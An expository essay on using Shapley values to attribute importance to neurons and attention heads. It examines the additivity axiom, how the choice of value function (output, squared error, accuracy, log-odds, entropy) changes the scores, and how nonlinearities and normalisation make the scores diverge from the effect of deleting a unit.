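The Shapley value needs only a number v(S) for each subset S of units, so it doesn't require the next layer to sum its inputs. If that layer multiplied them or picked the largest, there would still be a game once someone specified what replaces a missing input. If the sum runs all the way to the output, averaging over coalitions gives each unit a score that could be computed from a weight and a mean, or by removing that unit once from the full network. The wiring that makes the scores easiest to interpret therefore also makes the Shapley value redundant, so summation cannot be the reason for using it. Any reason to average over coalitions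 has to come from what happens to the sum afterwards, or from a value function other than the average output.

### A zero for the most active unit

The scores are exact in a plain sum, but they are still easy to misread. Unit 2 in the table moves every output by 5, more than any other unit does, but it scores zero because it raises two outputs and lowers the other two. Removing it changes the outputs from 13, 9, 3 and −1 to 8, 4, 8 and 4, and the average is still 6. Inputs 1 and 3 then give the same output, as do inputs 2 and 4.

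Unit 3 has the highest score, yet we could delete it without changing any output by adding its constant 3 to b. Pruning the lowest-scoring unit first would therefore remove the most informative unit and keep the most dispensable one.

A single ReLU unit cannot behave like unit 2. Its output is never negative and its outgoing weight has a fixed sign, so its average term is zero only if the unit never fires on the data or the weight is zero. A tanh unit can behave like unit 2, because its output ranges from −1 to 1. ReLU units still have a milder version of the problem, since one that fires strongly on a few rare inputs has a small average and so a small score.

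### Constants that move between units

Suppose we add 10 to unit 1's term on every input and subtract 10 from unit 2's. The two changes cancel in the sum, so the network computes the same function, but the scores become 12, −10 and 3. In general, moving any constant c from one term to another lowers the first term's score by c and raises the second's by c.

Training does little to prevent this, since the loss depends on the units' contributions only through their total. If each unit has its own adjustable constant, as with the learned curves of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, two training runs could arrive at the same function with very different scores. An ordinary ReLU layer has less freedom, but a unit that is active on every input can still have a larger or smaller bias, with b offsetting the difference.

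Statisticians face the same ambiguity when they fit additive models, which predict an outcome as a sum of one function per variable. They usually resolve it by centring, which means subtracting each function's average over the data and adding that average to b. If we do this to a layer and apply the formula above, every unit scores zero.

### Removing units by their average

Replacing a removed unit's output with its average has the same effect as centring. With this removal rule, the value of a coalition is

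$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,E[h_i] + \sum_{i\notin S} w_i\,E[h_i] = E[y]$$

Every unit contributes its average, whether it is running or removed. For running units this is because v is an average over the data, and for removed units it is because of the removal rule. So v equals E[y] for every coalition, including the empty one, and all marginal contributions and scores are zero. Resampling from the same data set gives the same result, because the resampled values have the same average.

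If the replacement averages come from a different data set, the scores are no longer zero. Unit i's score is then its weight times the difference between its average outputs on the two data sets. This score measures how the data sets differ, but a reader could easily mistake it for the unit's importance.

The information is still there one input at a time. For a single input x, the running units supply $w_i h_i(x)$ and the removed ones supply $w_i E[h_i]$, so the marginal contribution of unit i to any coalition is

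$$\phi_i(x) = w_i\big(h_i(x) - E[h_i]\big)$$

In the example, unit 1 scores 2, −2, 2 and −2 on the four inputs, unit 2 scores 5, 5, −5 and −5, and unit 3 always scores 0. On each input, the scores add up to the output minus its average of 6. Moving a constant between units doesn't change the scores, because the constant appears in both $h_i(x)$ and $E[h_i]$ and cancels.

Averaging the squares of these scores gives one number per unit, $w_i^2$ times the variance of $h_i$. Here the numbers are 4, 25 and 0, which is a sensible ranking. They add up to 29, the variance of the output, because the terms of units 1 and 2 are uncorrelated. If the terms were correlated, the sum would not equal the variance. For example, two units whose terms always cancel would both get large numbers, although together they have no effect on the output.

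In *Feature Importance*, a statistical critique of Shapley values, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) suggest as an axiom that a feature's importance in a linear model should be its squared coefficient, though they call this debatable. This would not work for neurons, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight divides $w_i^2$ by four without changing the network's function. Multiplying $w_i^2$ by the variance of $h_i$ removes the problem.

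Kumar and colleagues derive the per-input formula for the features of a linear model as $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient. In their view, the Shapley value is supported here by the common intuition that a larger coefficient in a linear model means a more important variable, if the variables are suitably scaled. Their derivation assumes that the features are independent, which the units of a layer rarely are. The conditional expectation requires this assumption, but replacing units with fixed averages doesn't.

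In one example, y = 3h₁ + h₂, and the two units are both 0 on half the inputs and both 1 on the other half. On an input where both are 1, average removal gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, in proportion to the weights. Under the conditional expectation, either unit's value determines the other's, so v is 2 with neither unit and 4 with one or both. Each unit therefore scores 1, and the game is no longer additive even though the output is still a plain sum.

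Sundararajan and Najmi give the general reason, which is that the set function v is built from the model but need not share its properties. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves a matching result for input features. When features are correlated, some functions that are sums of one term per feature still have interactions when measured with the conditional expectation. So if a layer feeds a plain sum, the prediction game is additive under zero, average or resampled replacement, but not necessarily under the conditional expectation.

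### The dispute over the additivity axiom

The argument so far has concerned sums inside the network, but the additivity axiom concerns sums of games. Critics have questioned this axiom for decades. Kumar and colleagues quote a 1994 textbook by the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who describe it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player axiom. Kumar and colleagues add that the sum of two games is not an especially meaningful notion. Basteck and Huettner (2023) are milder in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, where they call additivity technically desirable but say that its normative appeal is "arguably weaker" than that of the other axioms.

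To show how much depends on additivity, Kumar and colleagues drop the axiom and consider an equal split among all players except the null players. (Their printed formula divides by the number of null players, but it has to divide by the number of other players.) In the three-unit example, unit 2 would get 0 and units 1 and 3 would get equal shares of 2.5, however much their weights and outputs differed. They conclude that additivity "seems necessary" for a game-based score to provide any meaningful information about an additive model.

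That conclusion is too strong, because other requirements also rule out the equal split. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one called consistency. A player who adds the same amount c to every coalition must score c, and the other players' scores must be the same whether or not that player takes part. This strengthens the null player axiom, which covers only c = 0. In a plain sum, each unit adds a fixed amount to every coalition, so consistency requires its score to equal that amount.

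The Shapley value can be derived without assuming additivity. *Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) describes a 1985 theorem in which H. Peyton Young replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a player's score depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. If those contributions are the same in two games, the player's score must be the same too. Only the Shapley value satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry, so additivity follows from the three.

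For a plain sum, the argument compares the real game with a second game on the same units. Fix a unit $i$, let $c_i = w_i E[h_i]$, and suppose every unit in the second game adds $c_i$. All units are interchangeable in that game, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them $c_i$. Unit $i$ has the same marginal contributions in both games, so by Young's requirement it must also score $c_i$ in the real one. The equal split fails this requirement. If unit 3's contribution rose from 3 to 7, unit 1's share would rise from 2.5 to 4.5, even though unit 1 had not changed.

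Symmetry is essential here, though machine-learning papers sometimes treat it as optional. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) states that efficiency, the null player axiom and a monotonicity axiom closely related to Young's determine the Shapley value, and lists symmetry as an additional property. Those three axioms are not enough, because giving each player its marginal contribution in one fixed order also satisfies them. In the game of A, B and C from the first section, the order A, B, C gives 1, 3 and 1, whereas the Shapley values are 1.5, 2 and 1.5.

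Hart also describes a method, from 1989 work with Andreu Mas-Colell, that needs no second game. It assigns each coalition a number P, called its potential, starting with 0 for the empty coalition. A player's score in a coalition is the drop in P when that player leaves, and the scores must add up to the coalition's value. With A, B and C, the potentials of the single players are 1, 2 and 2. For AB, the two drops must add up to 4, so P(AB) is 3.5. In the same way, P(AC) is 3, P(BC) is 3.5 and P(ABC) is 5. The drops from ABC are then 1.5, 2 and 1.5, which are the Shapley scores. Like Neyman's theorem, this method uses only the game and its subgames, so the complaint about adding unrelated games does not apply. In a plain sum, the potential of S is v(S) − b.

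Basteck and Huettner replace additivity with the requirement that no group of players can raise its total score by reassigning value among its members, so long as the group's value and the outsiders' marginal contributions stay the same. Together with a weak monotonicity condition and the three remaining axioms, this again singles out the Shapley value in games of three or more players. Moving the constant 10 from unit 2 to unit 1 was a reassignment of this kind. The individual scores went from 2 and 0 to 12 and −10, but their sum remained 2. In a network, the total for a group of units therefore does not change when constants move within the group, though it can change when they cross the group's boundary. Under the equal split, the same move would raise the pair's total from 2.5 to 10/3, because unit 2 would stop being a null player and receive a share.

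The sum of two games is also easier to interpret than Kumar and colleagues allow. Hart suggests reading "sum" as "average". If chance will decide which of two equally probable games is played, a player's value beforehand is the average of its values in the two. A prediction game over a data set has this form, with one game per input, so a unit's score must be the average of its per-input scores. This is reasonable for a contribution to the average output, but it also makes unit 2's scores of 5, 5, −5 and −5 average to zero. Averaging the squares instead gives up additivity across inputs, which is the right decision for many purposes.

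Li and colleagues object to the axiom on different grounds. They judge a set of scores by adding players one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and summing the values of the coalitions formed. A random search quickly turned up two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible by this standard. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking is the worst possible, with a total of −30 compared with 0 for the best order.

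Such a reversal cannot happen in a plain sum. Li and colleagues prove that ranking by score is always optimal in an additive game, and the sum of two additive games is additive. Their example depends on strong interactions, and any rule that reduces a four-player game's sixteen values to four scores loses information about them. A nonlinear rule may lose less of what matters for ranking, and their experiments give some support for this. One candidate, the egalitarian least core, fixes the total of the scores and minimises the largest amount by which any coalition's value exceeds its members' combined score. If several solutions tie, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Li and colleagues show that it satisfies consistency and efficiency and lacks only linearity. In a plain sum it therefore gives each unit $w_i E[h_i]$, the same as the Shapley value.

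So the choice of axioms doesn't affect the scores in a plain sum, provided the axioms include something like consistency. For other models, Kumar and colleagues have a better argument than their doubts about additivity. They argue that Shapley scores are as uninformative for some non-additive models, such as a product of features, as the equal split is for linear ones. Young's theorem doesn't answer this argument, because it justifies the same scores from different axioms.

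### Why should importance add up?

Verdinelli and Wasserman question a different axiom, efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to a total. They see no reason to expect importance to add up this way, particularly when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature that scores ten times as much as another is ten times as important. And since most subsets of features make poor models, they wonder why the axioms should take those subsets into account.

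These questions have simple answers when the output is a plain sum. A score of 7.2 means that switching the unit off lowers the average output by 7.2. Switching off a unit with a score of 72 lowers it ten times as much, and switching off both lowers it by 79.2, because the effects add. Poor coalitions don't affect the scores, since a unit's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition. However, the scores measure contribution to the average output, which can differ greatly from importance, as unit 2 shows.

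Where units interact, Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves supply the best reply. Shapley scores solve a weighted least-squares problem. Among all ways of giving each player a fixed number, with the numbers summing to v(all) − v(none), Shapley scores give the closest weighted fit to v(S) across coalitions. On this reading, efficiency makes the approximation exact for the full layer and the empty one, without implying that importance is additive by nature. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the weights "non-intuitive", with some justification, since in a layer of ten units a coalition of one unit counts seventy times as much as a coalition of five. Someone who only wants a ranking doesn't need efficiency, and Li and colleagues note that many researchers regard it as redundant for that purpose.

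Verdinelli and Wasserman's 7.2 is also in different units from the scores in the table, because their value function is the model's squared prediction error. Squaring a sum produces a product for every pair of terms, so neurons can interact in the loss game even when the layer's outputs add up.

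## Choosing the value function: output, error, accuracy or probability

When the network's output is a plain sum, units can still interact if the value function v is squared error, accuracy or probability. The game is certain to be additive only if v is linear in the output, as an average is.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that in Shapley-based attribution "the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice". They are referring mainly to how to represent absent players, but even with the removal rule fixed, the choice of what to measure can reverse a ranking.

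### One network, three games

Suppose a network has output y = a + b, where unit a contributes +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half, and unit b always contributes 1, so the output is 3 or −1. A removed unit contributes zero. Squared error is the squared difference from the full network's output. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the output has the right sign, and an output of zero counts as half correct.

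| Value function | v(neither) | v(a) | v(b) | v(both) | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minus the average squared error | −5 | −1 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the sign | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unit a alone determines the sign every time, although it adds nothing on average and unit b supplies the whole average output. All three sets of scores are correct Shapley values.

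All three games also happen to be additive, but a small change can make such a game non-additive. Suppose two units contribute 2 each on every input, the bias is −1, and the right answer is always positive. Either unit alone makes the output positive, so accuracy is 0 with neither unit and 1 with one or both, and each unit scores 0.5. If the bias is −3, only the pair makes the output positive, and each unit again scores 0.5. In both networks the output is a sum, and each unit scores 2 in the average-output game.

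Accuracy is nevertheless a common choice for neurons, and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses prediction performance as the payoff. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against thresholded metrics like accuracy when looking for important components. A component that contributes substantially can appear irrelevant because its effect doesn't cross the threshold, while another gets all the credit because its effect does. Their advice concerns experiments that change one component at a time. Averaging over orders reduces the problem, since each unit gets many chances to be the one that crosses the threshold.

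### Squared error, worked out in general

Let $a_i$ be unit i's contribution to the output on a given input, t the target and ŷ the output of the full network. Assume that the bias is zero (if it isn't, subtract it from both t and ŷ). Expanding the square gives

$$v(S) = -E\Big[\big(t-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\big)^2\Big] = -E[t^2] + \sum_{i\in S}E[2ta_i-a_i^2] - 2\sum_{i<j;\; i,j\in S}E[a_ia_j]$$

The dividends can be read off the right-hand side. A single unit's is $E[2ta_i-a_i^2]$, a pair's is $-2E[a_ia_j]$, and no larger set has one. Each unit gets its own dividend and half of every pair dividend it belongs to:

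$$\phi_i = E[2ta_i-a_i^2]-\sum_{j\neq i}E[a_ia_j] = E\big[a_i(2t-\hat y)\big]$$

For unit a above, with the full output as target, this is the average of 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−1), which is 4. As in the prediction game, one pass through the data gives exact scores without running any coalitions.

Two ReLU units whose outgoing weights have the same sign never have a positive pair dividend, because the product of their contributions is never negative. They overlap whatever the target is. Even two constant units interact; for example, if they contribute 1 and 3, the product is 3 on every input.

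*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a catalogue of explanation methods for input features, lists error against the true label and error against the model's own full output as separate choices. The first measures performance and the second measures influence. In the formula above, the two scores differ by $2E[a_i(t-\hat y)]$, so a unit scores higher against the labels if, on average, it pushes the output in the direction of the remaining error, $t-\hat y$. This difference is zero for every unit if the output weights minimise the squared error on the data set. A gap between the two scores on the training data therefore means that the output layer is not fully fitted.

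If removing a unit sets it to its average instead of zero, and the target is the full output, the unit's score becomes the covariance of $a_i$ with ŷ. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) derives the same expression for dividing the variance of a portfolio among its assets. These scores add up to the variance of the output even when units are correlated, unlike the averaged squares in the previous section.

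One of their examples shows that pruning a unit with a negative score can increase the error. Suppose one unit contributes x and another −2x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The full output is −x, and the scores are −1 and 2. The first unit's score is negative because adding it to an empty layer moves the output the wrong way and raises the error from 1 to 4. But deleting it from the full network also raises the error, from 0 to 1. When the target is the full output, the full network has zero error, so no deletion can reduce it, however negative the unit's score.

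Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also note that a player formed by merging several others gets the sum of their scores. The same is true of the squared-error formula, because it is linear in $a_i$. So splitting a neuron into two can leave its total score unchanged even when the game is not additive.

### Log-odds, probability and the scale of averaging

A two-class classifier computes a log-odds z and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose z is 0 when the layer is empty, each of two units adds 2 to z, and the positive class is correct.

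| Value function | v(neither) | v(one) | v(both) | Score of each | Cost of deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | 0.337 | 0.109 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.241 | 0.101 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

On log-odds, a unit's score equals the drop in log-odds from deleting it. On probability, the score is 0.241, the average of a gain of 0.381 when the unit joins first and 0.101 when it joins second. Deleting the unit lowers the probability by only 0.101, so a reader who takes the score as the loss from pruning one unit will overestimate it by more than a factor of two, even though the score is calculated correctly.

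Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus a chosen wrong answer's. In a language model, this is nearly a linear function of the residual stream, apart from a normalisation step, so it stays close to the plain sum. Components that raise both logits equally don't affect it. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) measures an attention head's importance as the drop in the logit difference when the head's output is replaced by its mean.

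*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives evidence that the scale affects findings. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small sentences to complete, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They then ran the model on altered sentences and restored one attention head at a time to its activity on the original sentence. Earlier work had identified two heads that push against the right answer. When the sentences were altered by swapping names, the logit difference detected both heads, but probability detected only one. Probability can miss such heads because it has little room to fall when it is already low. The same problem may affect Shapley values, which the paper did not compute, because many runs in a Shapley calculation use small coalitions, where the correct answer's probability is often low.

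The logit difference can also mislead when coalitions are small. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that damage which only makes the model less certain can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

Changing the scale can change the sign of a score. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows this for simple two-feature models. A feature at its mean scores zero on log-odds, but if the average log-odds is positive, it scores above zero on both probability and the final yes-or-no decision. The same happens to a neuron under resampling. Suppose the log-odds is 2 plus a unit's contribution of −2, 0 or 2, each equally likely. When the contribution is 0, the unit scores 0 on log-odds. On probability, the actual value is 0.881 and the average over the three replacements is 0.788, so the unit scores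 0.093, because a replacement of −2 lowers the probability more than a replacement of 2 raises it.

Resampling also requires choosing whether to average before or after converting log-odds to probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a log-odds that is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability is 0.741, which corresponds to a log-odds of 1.05. A paper that reports scores "on log-odds" could be using either number.

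Converting scores from one scale to the other doesn't solve the problem. If two units add 1 and 3 to a log-odds of 0, their Shapley values on probability are 0.1302 and 0.3518. Rescaling the log-odds scores to the same total gives 0.1205 and 0.3615. Rescaling preserves the ranking on a single input, but the conversion factor varies between inputs, so the ranking over a data set can still change. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows that rescaling changed the order of a model's most important features in this way.

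### One input or the whole data set

Average loss and accuracy, like average output, are averages over inputs, so a unit's score in these games is also the average of its per-input scores. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) relies on this property in SAGE, a method that scores input features by how much they reduce a model's loss.

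Rozemberczki and colleagues write that the scores on two data sets can be added to get the scores on the pooled data. This is true for total loss, but scores based on average loss must be averaged, with more weight on the larger data set if the sizes differ. For perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, neither adding nor averaging works.

Averaging preserves totals, but it hides cancellations. Here are the per-input scores for y = a + b:

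| | Input with a = 2 | Input with a = −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: score of a | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Output: score of b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error: score of a | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared error: score of b | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Squared error: pair dividend | −4 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, the two units interact strongly on each input, but the interactions have opposite signs and cancel, so the averaged game is additive. A test for additivity on the whole data set would not detect these interactions. Averaging absolute scores keeps unit a's score from cancelling to zero in the first row, but the results no longer add up to v(all) − v(none).

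Additivity also helps interpret combined measures. To find filters that attackers exploit, Ghorbani and Zou set v to the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the ordinary accuracy scores, which they take as a sign that filters interact differently on attacked images. But by additivity, each of these scores is a success-rate score minus an accuracy score, so some of the low correlation may come from the subtraction itself. Comparing the success-rate scores alone with the accuracy scores would show whether it does.

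Value functions also differ in whether they need labels. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) scores a vision-language model's inputs in two games. The first measures whether an input moves the answer towards what the model would predict from text alone, which requires no labels. The second measures whether it moves the answer away from the correct one. In both games a positive score marks an undesirable effect, the reverse of the usual convention.

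### Outputs made of many numbers

An image generator outputs thousands of pixel values, and a language model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, let v(S) be the whole array of outputs and average the marginal contributions element by element. They call the result a unit's Shapley Mode. It has the same shape as the output, so for a generator of 32 colour images it contains one number for each colour channel of each pixel in each image. Each number is an ordinary Shapley value for a separate game, and the same runs of the network can be used to compute them all.

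No rule that satisfies the axioms can take the relations between pixels into account. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove that efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity force the scores to be computed separately for each output. This follows from the dividend argument. Each dividend is now a list of numbers, but symmetry still makes the members of a set share it equally, and additivity again determines the scores.

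We can compute a unit's score for any linear summary of the output from the modes. For example, its score for the average brightness of an image is the average of its pixel scores, and its score for a logit difference is the difference between its scores for the two logits. Nonlinear summaries, such as a probability or whether a face is smiling, each require a separate game with that summary as the value function.

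Dixit and colleagues also use single-number payoffs. For arithmetic problems given to a language model, one payoff is the number of single-digit edits needed to correct the model's answer. This is a good choice because squared error would count a wrong digit in the millions place a trillion times as much as the same mistake in the last place.

### Entropy as a value function

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, May 2026) proposes a value function that doesn't involve the model's output. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For 500 maths word problems, Bouchaffra recorded the positions each head attended to most. The value of a set of heads is the Shannon entropy H of their joint record, which measures how much the record varies from one problem to the next.

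Bouchaffra computes these values without removing any heads, so they don't measure what the model would lose without one. A head would get a positive score if its attention varied, even if the later layers ignored its output. A head that always attends to the previous token would score low, because its record would be the same for every text of a given length. Such a head can still be essential. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and fails without a previous-token head.

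There is also a sign error. Bouchaffra approximates the Shapley value by keeping only the dividends of single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i \approx H_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i} I(i;j)$$

Here I(i;j) is the mutual information of two heads, or how much knowing one head's record reduces uncertainty about the other's. If v is the entropy H, the pair dividend is $H_{ij}-H_i-H_j$, which equals −I(i;j). Sharing information should therefore lower a head's score, but this formula raises the score instead. The appendix derives a free energy that contains −H, then writes that term as +H in the next line. The scores use v = +H for single heads and v = −H for pairs, so they don't approximate the Shapley values of either game.

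The sample size is also a problem. In the first layer of BERT, an early language model, nearly every pair dividend is about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the highest entropy that can be measured from 500 problems. A pair reaches this limit when each head's record is different for every problem. Any two such heads appear perfectly dependent, whether or not they do similar things. With 1,000 problems, the limit would be 6.908. The uniform values are therefore poor evidence for Bouchaffra's conclusion that the heads are redundant.

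The approximation is also far from the exact value at this ceiling. If all 12 heads in a layer reach the ceiling, every non-empty coalition has an entropy of 6.215, and the exact Shapley value of each head is 0.52, while Bouchaffra's formula gives about 40.

The scores have some practical support. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38. Random removal sometimes did better, though, when fewer than about 12% of the heads were removed. These results suggest that heads with steady attention patterns are often dispensable in GPT-2. The scores measure how varied a head's attention is, plus how much that variation overlaps with other heads'.

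Information about the correct label can be a sound basis for a value function. Covert and colleagues show that, for input features and an optimal model, the cross-entropy version of their game assigns each set of features a value equal to its mutual information with the label. This result doesn't carry over directly to a layer, because the later layers are not optimal for every coalition. The loss game for neurons measures how well the existing later layers can use the units that remain.

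### Matching the value function to the question

| Question | Value function | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the unit add to the network's output? | The output, scored one input at a time | Opposite effects cancel when averaged |
| Does the unit favour one answer over another? | The difference between their logits | General damage can look like an improvement |
| How much does the unit change the predicted probability? | The probability | The score can be far from the cost of deleting the unit |
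| Does the unit make predictions more correct? | Minus the loss against the true labels | Units interact even if the output is a plain sum |
| How far does the output depend on the unit? | Minus the squared distance from the full output | Helpful and harmful influence count alike |
| Does the unit matter for final decisions? | Accuracy, or recall for a single class | Effects that stop short of the threshold disappear |
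| Which parts of an image does the unit affect? | Every pixel value, as in Shapley Modes | Nonlinear properties of the image need a separate game |
| How varied is a head's attention? | The entropy of its attention record | The score does not measure an effect on the output |

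## When a nonlinear function follows the sum: what the scores hide

Squared error and accuracy make units interact after the network produces its output. In most layers, units also interact earlier, because the sums they feed into pass through nonlinear functions before reaching the output. The game can therefore be non-additive even when v is the output itself.

Take two units that contribute a and b to a sum, let the output be g(a + b) for some function g, and let a removed unit contribute zero. (We can treat any bias as part of g.) The pair's dividend is

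$$d = g(a+b) - g(a) - g(b) + g(0)$$

A pair's dividend is zero if g is a straight line over the sums that coalitions can reach. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of 5 and receives −1 and −2 from two units. The four coalitions give sums of 5, 4, 3 and 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the game is additive. With a bias of 2, the sums are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the pair has a dividend of 1.

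A ReLU therefore creates interactions only if some coalition switches it on or off. For a given input, the lowest sum a coalition can produce is the bias plus all the negative contributions, and the highest is the bias plus all the positive ones. If both sums have the same sign, no coalition can switch that ReLU. In a layer with hundreds of units and both positive and negative contributions, the two signs will usually differ.

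The sign of the interaction depends on how g bends. A ReLU bends upwards, so two units that push its input the same way have a dividend of zero or more, and two that push in opposite ways have a dividend of zero or less. A function that levels off, such as a cap, reverses these signs. When several ReLUs feed the output, their dividends add and can cancel. For example, ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) is just s, so a network can contain ReLUs that keep switching on and off and still give an additive game.

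### Four circuits with two units

In each of these circuits a and b are both 1:

| Output | v(neither) | v(either alone) | v(both) | Dividends of a, b and the pair | Score of each | Change when one is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
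| Absolute value of a − b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | +1 |

The top three circuits have identical scores, but deleting one unit removes half the output when the units add, all of it when both are needed, and none of it when either is enough. In the bottom circuit, both units score zero, yet deleting either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

With two units, a unit's score is the average of what it adds to an empty layer and what it adds when the other unit is already present. For the circuits in the table, those two numbers are (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Publishing both numbers alongside the score would be enough to tell the circuits apart. In larger layers, each score averages more than two numbers.

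The additive prediction is also wrong for the non-additive circuits. For a alone, it is 0.5 in the top three circuits, where the true values are 0.5, 0 and 1, and 0 in the bottom circuit, where the true value is 1.

### Normalisation

Language models usually divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Because of this step, called LayerNorm or RMSNorm depending on the variant, every unit that writes to the stream affects the contributions of all the others.

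Suppose the output is a/√(a² + b²), with a = b = 1. We take the value of the empty layer as 0, because real networks add a tiny constant to the divisor, which avoids the formula's 0/0. The value is 1 with only a, 0 with only b, and 0.707 with both. So a scores 0.854 and b scores −0.146, although b affects the output only through the divisor. Neither score matches the effect of deleting that neuron from the full layer, since deleting a lowers the output by 0.707 and deleting b raises it by 0.293.

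The mismatch grows with the number of units. With 99 units like b, the full output is 0.1, and deleting a removes all of it. But a often joins when few other units are running and the divisor is small, so it scores 0.186, almost twice the full output. The other units score about −0.0009 each. In a real layer game the effect should be milder, because the other layers still write to the stream and keep the divisor from shrinking so far.

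Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single attention heads. Let L be the logit of the correct next token and D the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to L with the divisor held fixed. If removing the head changes its direct effect by ΔD and the divisor from S to S′, the logit changes by

$$\Delta L = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

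Suppose the logit L is 10, the head adds 0.5, and removing it shrinks the divisor by 2%, so S/S′ is about 1.02. The logit then falls by only about 0.31, because the smaller divisor scales the remaining 9.5 up to about 9.69.

How often the divisor shrinks depends on how the head's output is removed. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the small language model Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank in 91% of cases when they resampled the head's output, in 99% when they replaced it with its average, and in all cases when they replaced it with zero. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging.

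### When units multiply

In their objection about products, Kumar and colleagues assume independent inputs that average zero. Replacing any factor with its average makes the product zero, so all the factors are equally necessary and get the same score. For example, factors of 10, 0.5 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and each scores 2/3.

This carries over to units, since many language models multiply signals inside each layer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, that all compute a neuron's activation as the product of a gate and a second term. If these two factors are the players and removing one sets it to zero, they always get equal scores, whatever their averages. If removing one sets it to its average, and the averages are not zero, the factors' sizes again affect how the score is split. For example,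 if the factors are 3 and 1 and both average 1, their scores are 2 and 0.

Equal scores are defensible for a product. Doubling one factor and halving another leaves the output unchanged, so the size of a factor has no fixed meaning. But Kumar and colleagues ask which change would affect the output most, and equal scores don't show that. Adding 1 to the factor of 0.5 triples the output, while adding 1 to the factor of 10 raises it by only a tenth.

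Another of their examples has only one input, so there are no interactions. The output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and its average over the data is 0, so x gets a score of 2. The output peaks at x = 1, so raising x would lower it, though the positive score might suggest the opposite. Similarly, amplifying a neuron with a high positive score can lower the output, because the score compares the neuron's actual activity only with its removal.

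### Relevant units that score zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that scores like the zeros in the bottom circuit make the Shapley value unsuitable as a measure of importance. They work with input features, and call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

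They then computed every score for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For 11.9% of the functions, some relevant feature scored zero on at least one input. For 99.7%, some irrelevant feature had a non-zero score on at least one input. They conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed".

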